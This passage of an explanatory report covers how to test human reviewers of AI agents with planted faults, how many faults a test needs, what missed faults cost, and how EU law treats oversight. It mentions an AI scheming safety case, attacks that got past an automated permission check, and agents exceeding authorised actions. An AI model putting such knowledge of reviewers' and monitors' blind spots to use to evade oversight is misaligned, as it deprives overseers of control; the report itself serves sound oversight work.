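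A good filter also raises the base rate without anyone planting faults. If it removes 900 of 1,000 items, including only one of the ten faults, the share of faults among the rest rises from 1% to 9%. The reviewer can now catch at most nine, so the filter leads to more caught faults only if their catch rate rises by more than a ninth, for example from 50% to above about 56%. The Airport Scanner results may still apply after filtering, because an extremely rare type of fault may stay rare. Automated rules are a better defence against such faults where someone can define them, as with a payment to an account the company has never used.

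Fewer prompts should also slow habituation, but this hasn't been shown to improve catch rates. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 didn't catch a larger share of the excessive actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to set in, and developers can face hundreds a day. An organisation that reduces its prompts should therefore count all the faults that get through, including those that no longer reach the reviewer.

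## Testing a reviewer with planted faults

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known faults among real items, without waiting for real faults to appear. If a reviewer sees 200 items a day and one in 1,000 is a fault, 29 real faults take about 145 working days to appear, and nobody may notice the ones the reviewer misses. If the organisation plants two faults a day, the reviewer sees 29 in about 15 working days.

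### Artificial threats in airport X-rays

Many airports already test their screeners this way with *threat image projection*, software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag during normal screening. The screener has a limited time to report it. A message then tells the screener whether they detected or missed the artificial threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Screeners also get a message if they report a threat when the software hasn't inserted one, in which case the bag may hold a real weapon.

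The software records the share of artificial threats that each screener detects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average of 88% at one European airport and cited earlier figures of about 80% and 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work.

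These scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch. Screeners who do well on artificial threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. In some unrealistic images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

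Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88% is likely too high for real ones. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. The study could find only flaws that screeners recognised, and they rarely see real threats to compare with, so it may have missed some. Becker and colleagues cite miss rates of up to 95% for screeners at work. These aren't a fair comparison, but they are a reason not to treat a projection score as a real catch rate.

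A screener can also score highly by stopping too many bags. In a separate paper, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using d′ and a related measure of sensitivity, A′, instead of the detection rate alone.

At the airport in the study, each artificial threat appeared about 376 times a year on average, so its miss rate showed how hard it was to spot. Most employers of AI reviewers lack this much data. If only one person reviews an AI system, each planted fault may appear only once, and a miss could mean that the fault was hard to spot or that the reviewer was careless. Asking a few qualified colleagues to review the same items helps to show which explanation is right.

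### Who tests reviewers of AI this way

There is little public evidence that organisations routinely plant faults in the work of people who review AI. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is the closest published example, but it tested hired participants once, rather than employees in their usual jobs. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers detect them, and share the results anonymously with the team. The article doesn't name a bank that follows this advice.

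Regulation could make such tests more common. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer is trained and has a stop button. Or the organisation could test whether reviewers detect problematic outputs and override them.

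Checklists need few resources, but a reviewer can satisfy every item and still miss most faults. Tests need people who can design and interpret experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The organisation should therefore set its pass mark before the test. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues still listed evaluating human oversight as an open challenge.

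### Making the faults

The tester first lists the kinds of fault that matter, using past incidents, near misses and the organisation's written standard. Litvak, who planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, began with 62 categories based partly on existing checklists. A test for one person needs a shorter list, because each kind of fault needs enough examples for a usable score.

The next step is to write the examples, which are easy to make too obvious. Litvak's first errors were so basic that AI models quickly reached the top of the scale. Making better ones often required deleting information from a paper as well as inserting mistakes. An organisation can also reuse real faults from its own records, with the names and amounts changed.

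Each fault needs a matching sound item that looks about as suspicious. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by stopping every payment to a new account, for example. A test for the person who reviews supplier payments might include these pairs:

| Kind of fault | Planted fault | Matching sound item |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The invoice has a new bank account, and nobody has rung the supplier | The invoice has a new bank account, and a note records the call that confirmed it |
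| Missing evidence | There is no delivery note | The delivery note is in the folder for a related order |
| Duplicate payment | The company paid the same invoice last month | A second invoice for the same amount has its own order |
| Wrong amount | The invoice includes goods that the company returned | The invoice deducts the returned goods |

Other experts should then check the answer key. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments, has a procedure worth copying. Human validators see the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one or answer "unclear". They then learn what the flaw is and judge it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Choosing first matters because a flaw can seem obvious once pointed out. But comparing two versions is easier than reviewing one, so a fault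 validators find quickly may still be hard for the reviewer to catch.

Missing context can make an item ambiguous. In the browser game from scalex.dev, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays a settings file from the user's computer. Only some developers keep passwords in that file, so players couldn't tell whether the command was dangerous. A tester should supply the missing fact or drop the item.

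### Planting them safely

A planted action must not be able to run. Anthropic solved this by changing only the text of the approval prompt.

A test needs a more elaborate set-up if the reviewer can open the records behind a payment. The tester must put the fault into copies of all the relevant records, because a careful reviewer would otherwise notice that the records don't match. The "Pay" button must lead to a dummy system, and the account number should be one that the bank would reject if that system failed. If the fault is planted in finished work, somebody might use it. A false radiology report, for example, should never enter a real patient's record, even briefly. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has decided, before they ring the supplier or warn a colleague.

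The tester then mixes the planted items into ordinary work at random times. They should arrive in the same format and at the same speed as other items. The nine screeners whom Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed had noticed no giveaways outside the image, such as a short delay or a noise from the computer. Spreading the faults across the whole session also lets the tester check whether the catch rate falls towards the end.

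Completely invented cases are easier to check for mistakes but may be easier to recognise as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out the same problem with images that combine a threat and a bag in advance. The quality of those images can be checked, but they work only where the screener can't see the real bag. Someone who has paid the same 40 suppliers for years will notice an unfamiliar one, so an altered copy of a genuine invoice is a better test for that person.

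### Scoring, feedback and fresh items

The tester should record misses and false alarms separately for each kind of fault, because one average for a whole category can hide a weakness within it. In the browser game, three dangerous commands ran a project script with an ordinary name, such as "analyze". The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed what the script would do, but players still missed these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that sent data out or ran outside code.

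The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of faults in the test. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of wrong amounts but only 50% of missing documents. If the test has equal numbers of each, the score is 72.5%. If missing documents make up 80% of the real faults, the catch rate at work will be about 59%:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

A reviewer may also hold an item and ask for more information. This prevents the harm, so it counts as a catch if the item is faulty and as a false alarm if the item already contains everything needed to approve it. A short written reason helps show whether the reviewer found the planted fault or stopped the item for something unrelated. If the reviewer stops an ordinary item, someone has to investigate before counting it as a false alarm, because it may contain a real fault.

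The reviewer should see the right answer and the evidence for it after each planted item, because feedback may have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* catch more faults. But feedback also spoils the item for later use.

A retest therefore needs new examples, as in the test of Anthropic's automated check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then used a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the new attacks that the old version would have missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared.

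It isn't clear how often an organisation should retest its reviewers. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible times to retest. A new reviewer needs a new test, and a new version of the AI system may make mistakes that the old test didn't include.

### How many faults a test needs

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults has a score of 90%, but the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 68 to 99%. At the bottom of that range, a reviewer would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more. At the top, they would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 18, 3) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 19, 2) the upper one. The range narrows slowly as the test grows:

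| Faults caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–94% |

Sometimes the organisation only needs to know that the catch rate is above a minimum. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of catching n faults in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is higher, that chance must be no more than 5%:

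0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 29

A reviewer who catches 29 out of 29 has therefore passed. To show a catch rate above 99%, the reviewer must catch 299 planted faults in a row, which takes about 150 working days at two a day. Waiting for 299 real faults at the rates in the opening example would take almost 1,500 working days.

Demanding a perfect score has a drawback, because good reviewers will often fail. Someone with a true catch rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A longer test can allow a few misses and still show that the rate is above 90%:

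| Planted faults | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |

Comparing two reviewers takes even more faults. If one catches 80% and the other 90%, each needs to see about 200 faults for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each saw only 20, the weaker reviewer would match or beat the stronger one about a quarter of the time.

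These calculations assume that the faults are independent and equally hard to catch. Twenty-nine invoices with the same altered account number are closer to one trial than to 29, because a reviewer who knows to look for that change will catch them all. Each kind of fault also needs its own sample. If four of the 29 faults are omissions, catching all four shows only that the reviewer's catch rate for omissions is above about 47%. An organisation with limited time should mainly plant the few kinds of fault that would do the most harm.

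Estimating the false-alarm rate also requires a sample. If a reviewer accepts all 60 matching sound items, the organisation can be 95% confident that the reviewer's false-alarm rate on such items is below 5%.

### Why a good score can mislead

Planted faults are usually more common than real ones, and people catch more of what they see often. In the opening example, the two planted faults a day are ten times as frequent as the real ones. The tester can check whether frequency affects the catch rate by planting similar faults at a high rate for some weeks and a low rate for others. About 32 faults at each rate would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 60%. At one fault every two days, the low-rate period would take about 64 working days. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more faults, so several reviewers may have to take part.

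Planted faults make a reviewer more vigilant, and this benefit lasts as long as the organisation keeps planting them. The reviewer's score measures performance while faults are regularly planted, so it may no longer apply if the organisation ends the programme to save money.

Planted faults may also be more obvious than real ones. The best check is to include real faults that got past other people and compare the catch rates for the two kinds. Auditing items the reviewer accepted is more direct but can be very slow. If one item in 1,000 is faulty and the reviewer misses 20% of faults, an auditor would have to examine about 5,000 items to find one miss. Auditing the riskiest items first will usually find more, although the result doesn't represent all the work.

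The tester can check whether planted items are recognisable by mixing planted items that contain no fault with ordinary items and asking colleagues which are planted. If the colleagues do better than chance, something other than a fault distinguishes the planted items.

Reviewers who know they are taking a test may work harder than usual. An employer can tell reviewers that planted faults appear throughout the year without telling them when. It can then compare an announced test week with ordinary weeks. If a reviewer opens twice as many supporting documents in the test week, that week's score is probably too high.

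A test based on old failures may not cover the mistakes a new system makes. Wen and colleagues' experiment also showed that a model's mistakes can become harder to catch after further training. After an update, experts should run the new version on typical tasks, collect its mistakes, and add them to the test. The tester can also ask someone who hasn't seen the list of faults to write a few. If the reviewer does much worse on these than on the listed faults, the list is too narrow.

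### Substitutes for a catch rate

Planting faults takes time, and most organisations already have other figures that look like measures of oversight.

The *approval rate* is the easiest measure to collect. A rise may mean the agent has improved or the reviewer has stopped reading, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two. A change in the rate, especially a sudden one, is still a reason to investigate.

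A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident about the faults they missed. Coney recommends in *American Banker* that reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking an output, and treats high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency. The organisation needs an answer key to measure accuracy, so these ratings can supplement planted faults but can't replace them.

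Activity logs can record that a reviewer opened a document or asked a question, but not whether it was the right one. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one person said that even a long exchange with an AI system could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Eye tracking didn't solve the problem. Across all participants, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they resolved a silent fault than when they missed one (147 and 167). But among the 16 people who resolved one fault and missed another, the pattern reversed, so an employer who set a target for eye movements could reward the wrong behaviour.

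A very short *time spent* on an item can rule out a proper check, but a long one doesn't prove that the reviewer checked properly, since they may have been confused or away from the desk. If managers reward longer reviews, reviewers can also leave an item open while they do something else.

*Agreement with the AI* is the most misleading of these figures, because a reviewer who accepts every fault agrees with the system every time. Comparing the reviewer with a separate automated checker is better, but the checker also misses some faults. If Anthropic had scored its testers by their agreement with its classifier, it would have given them credit for 110 dangerous commands that both had let through. It would also have marked them wrong for the six that they blocked and the classifier allowed.

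### Fairness to the reviewer

Reviewers should know in advance that the material they review will contain planted faults, who will see the results, and what will happen after a low score. They should also be able to challenge an item in the answer key.

Failing a small test is a weak reason to discipline anyone. Suppose an employer plants 20 faults a month and expects reviewers to catch at least 18. Someone whose true catch rate is exactly 90% would miss that target about one month in three. Giving the reviewer more training and another test, as the airports do, is fairer than a penalty, and more useful if the reviewer does have a problem.

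A reviewer may also miss a planted fault because the job is badly designed. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. If several competent people miss the same planted fault, the employer should first check whether the screen showed the evidence and whether the reviewers had time to read it.

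## Deciding what to entrust to one reviewer

An organisation that knows a reviewer's catch rate can estimate how many faults will get past that person:

faults that pass = items × base rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and one in 1,000 is a fault, so the reviewer sees ten faults a month. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the reviewer would miss about 8.6 of them, compared with one at a 90% catch rate.

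The catch rate should come from testing the reviewer in their own job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* observes that oversight research is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks, so published rates are a rough guide at best. After a small test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is a safer figure than the score. Someone who catches 18 of 20 planted faults scores 90%, but their true rate could be 68%, in which case they would miss about three faults a month instead of one.

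### What a missed fault costs

Missed faults differ in how much damage they do and whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that combined the two. Overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

An organisation can make the same distinction in money. If r is the share of missed faults that someone notices and undoes in time, then

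average harm per missed fault = r × cost of undoing it + (1 − r) × full damage

Suppose an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files. Restoring them from a backup costs £50, and losing them for good costs £5,000. If someone notices 95% of the deletions in time, the average harm is about £300, and £250 of that comes from the 5% that nobody notices. A backup does little to reduce the harm from unnoticed faults, because the company may overwrite it before anyone discovers them.

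False alarms also cost money. At the rates in Yan's experiment (60% of faults caught, 6% false alarms and eight seconds per decision), a reviewer of the 10,000 actions would stop six faults and about 600 sound actions. Reviewing them all would take 22 hours a month, and sorting out the false alarms would add another 50 hours if each took five minutes.

At £30 an hour, the review would cost about £2,200 a month. If the company has backups, the review would prevent about £1,800 of harm, so it wouldn't pay for itself. Without backups, it would prevent £30,000 of harm, but the four faults that still passed review would cost £20,000.

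An average can also hide a rare disaster. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of a single accepted software change doing enormous damage. In 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.

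Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's faults could do $460 million of damage. If the agent makes ten faults a month and the reviewer catches 90% of them, 12 get through each year, and the average loss from such a disaster is about $550,000 a year. In any given year, though, the company would almost certainly lose nothing this way, with about a 0.12% chance of losing $460 million. It therefore needs to know the most damage one missed fault could do, as well as the average loss.

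### Why two layers catch less than expected

Many organisations have both an automated check and a human reviewer. It is tempting to multiply their miss rates to find out how many faults get past both, but that works only if their mistakes are independent. Anthropic's tester study shows what can happen when they aren't:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
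| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16, raising the share stopped to 90.5%. They actually caught six, which raised it to 89.6%.

The correct calculation uses the person's miss rate on the faults that the classifier missed:

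11.0% × 94.8% ≈ 10.4% of faults get past both

Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and the classifier. With only six catches, the testers' true catch rate on these commands could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A single deceptive command that many testers saw could also explain much of the overlap between what they missed and what the classifier missed. The overlap could be worse at work, because the testers decided without the classifier, and someone who knows that an automated check has already passed an action may look at it less carefully.

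These figures are a weak argument for having a person approve everything the classifier allows. Of ten faults a month, about 1.1 would reach the reviewer, among nearly 10,000 sound actions. If the reviewer caught 5% of such faults, as the testers did, they would stop about one every year and a half.

How often the classifier misses unsafe actions also depends on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test from 2026, found that when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous, the classifier missed most of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised.

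A person adds more when they have evidence that the automated check lacks. Passi and Singh give an example in *The Oversight Fallacy* from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the benchmark's tolerance, and a check of the output alone would have passed it. The researchers found the fault by examining how the agent had reached the result.

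That is one case, and the researchers were experts with time to investigate. Still, it suggests asking what information a human reviewer will have that the automated check lacks. For example, the person who made an ambiguous request knows what they meant by it.

### Three positions on human review

Anthropic would leave routine approvals to automated checks and have people review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start with the automated check on every plan. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must switch modes or run the command themselves.

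The tester study supports the first half of this position, but the second half is largely untested. Anthropic's advice makes sense if people take more care over a few important decisions than over hundreds of small ones. That is plausible, but seeing fewer prompts didn't help Yan's participants.

Another response is to redesign the system around the reviewer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that developers build agents to display their own processing and neglect what a person needs to oversee them. They recommend written limits on what an agent may do alone, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and explicit verification before consequential steps. The agent could also show all its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work, and a second person could review the most consequential ones.

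Better training won't necessarily make human oversight unnecessary. If developers count tired users' approvals as successes, training may produce more confident, easy-to-skim summaries and lead users to review even less carefully.

Passi and Singh add that a pause button is useful only if the person knows enough about the agent and can see what it is doing. Following an agent's work can take a lot of reading. In one study they describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They warn that people without the means to supervise an agent become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

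Little direct evidence from AI agents supports this position's proposals. Passi and Singh's fieldwork doesn't measure catch rates, and the redesigned interface in the third Microsoft study made reviewers faster without helping them catch more faults. Extra checks also use time that the agent was meant to save. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action.

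A third group of critics objects to using human review as a reason to deploy a system when nobody has shown that the review works. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in 2022. A rule that requires human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable even if the overseers can't correct it.

Barrett and colleagues raise a similar problem with Google DeepMind's *safety case* for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to succeed.

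Barrett and colleagues reply that DeepMind didn't specify what this oversight would involve in practice. They also consider the comparison with employees weak because AI systems work faster, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more output than people can realistically review. However, Barrett and colleagues had limited contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

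A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of faults can still be useful, and removing them could make things worse. But the organisation should credit the reviewer only with the faults they have been shown to catch, and ask whether it would still deploy the system on that basis.

Anthropic, Green, and Mitchell and her co-authors all reject routine approval of every action as a sufficient safeguard. Mitchell and her co-authors also agree with Anthropic that automated checks should do work that needs no human judgement. The three disagree mainly about what to do when a reviewer performs badly. Anthropic would hand more decisions to a classifier, Mitchell and her co-authors would improve the reviewer's working conditions, and Green's argument implies that the organisation may have to do without the system.

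An organisation can first automate the checks that a machine does better, then redesign the reviewer's job around what remains, and then test the reviewer again. If too many serious faults still get through, it shouldn't use human review to justify deployment.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight of a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That authority has to include being allowed to reject an output.

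The AI Act's division of duties between providers and deployers doesn't match the causes of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload and working conditions. The Act names automation bias only in the provider's duties. They argue that deployers should share the duty for any causes they control.

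Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, before the deployer acts on it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Two people can still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image, so the second check is most useful when it draws on other evidence.

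The National Law Review reports that these duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Many coding agents and payment systems will fall outside both groups, so their users may have no duty under these articles.

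A nominal human review can even help a system avoid the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and no authority checks that decision before sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them.

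European data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that this restriction can apply even when a person has the formal power to decide, if the automated result was decisive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make decisions that count as automated under data protection law.

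### Can awareness be tested or enforced?

Laux and Ruschemeier think a provider can't meet its duty merely with a notice that people tend to trust automation too much, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Bahner and colleagues' results support this view, since most of the students who received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm.

An authority could use a questionnaire to test whether reviewers are aware of automation bias, but correct answers wouldn't show that this awareness changes their behaviour. Proving automation bias after an accident is also difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision is rarely enough, that recreating the conditions in an experiment would be expensive, and that people may disagree about what the right decision was. For now, they see expert testimony as the most practical evidence. Experts could examine the warnings reviewers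 received and the time they spent on each decision.

Planted faults could provide better evidence because they produce many decisions with known answers. A low catch rate alone wouldn't prove automation bias, since the reviewer may lack the knowledge to spot the faults or the screen may hide the evidence. The tester also needs to know how the reviewer performs without the AI's recommendation. If a reviewer accepts 20% of unsuitable loan applications when working alone and 50% of similar ones that the AI has recommended, the extra 30 percentage points are evidence of deference to the AI.

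The tester should make the same comparison for sound applications, because wrongly turning down a loan applicant also does harm. The AI Act mentions deference to AI output but not the opposite error of rejecting good output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage reviewers to reject too much.

Even a good test won't settle what a fair decision is, and many deployers will lack information about the model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into practical questions for companies that build hiring systems. They found that a company that builds on another firm's model may be unable to get the technical details it needs, which makes oversight harder for the employer using the system.

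### A decision procedure

The questions in the table can help an organisation choose whether to leave a decision to one reviewer. The examples are a coding agent that edits files in a project with a complete version history, and the agent that pays suppliers such as Harlow Print. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Editing project files | Paying a supplier's new account |
|---|---|---|
| How many faults are likely? | 5 in 5,000 edits a month | 2.4 in 120 payments a year |
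| What does a missed fault cost? | About £35 on average, because someone nearly always notices and restores the file | £4,860, probably lost for good |
| What can an automated rule do? | Run tests and block edits outside the project | Hold any payment to an account that differs from the record |
| What would one reviewer add? | At most £175 a month, for about 42 hours' work | About £10,500 a year at a 90% catch rate, for 30 hours' work |
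| What is the worst that one miss could do? | A faulty program reaches customers | The company loses its largest permitted payment |
| Who should decide? | The automated check, with a person reviewing the finished program before release | One tested reviewer, up to a set amount |

For the files, even a perfect reviewer who took 30 seconds per edit would cost far more than they saved. Review is worth the cost when the agent wants to run a command that discards work not saved to the version history, because that work can't be restored. Anthropic's classifier now receives information about unsaved work before it judges such a command. An organisation that can't check for unsaved work automatically should send those commands to a person.

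For the payments, the rule reduces the reviewer's work to about ten cases a month, which leaves 15 minutes to ring each supplier on a number the company already had. A 90% catch rate would reduce the annual cost of fraud from about £11,700 without review to about £1,200. But if a fraudster has already changed the account in the supplier's record, the rule won't find a mismatch, so the payment won't reach the reviewer. The company therefore also needs to control who can edit the records.

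The largest payment that one reviewer can approve alone should depend on how much the company could afford to lose. If missing a single bad payment of £2 million would ruin the company, a 90% catch rate isn't enough, and proving that the reviewer's rate is much higher could take hundreds of planted faults. In that case, a second person should separately confirm the account with the supplier, or the company should not let the agent make payments of that size.
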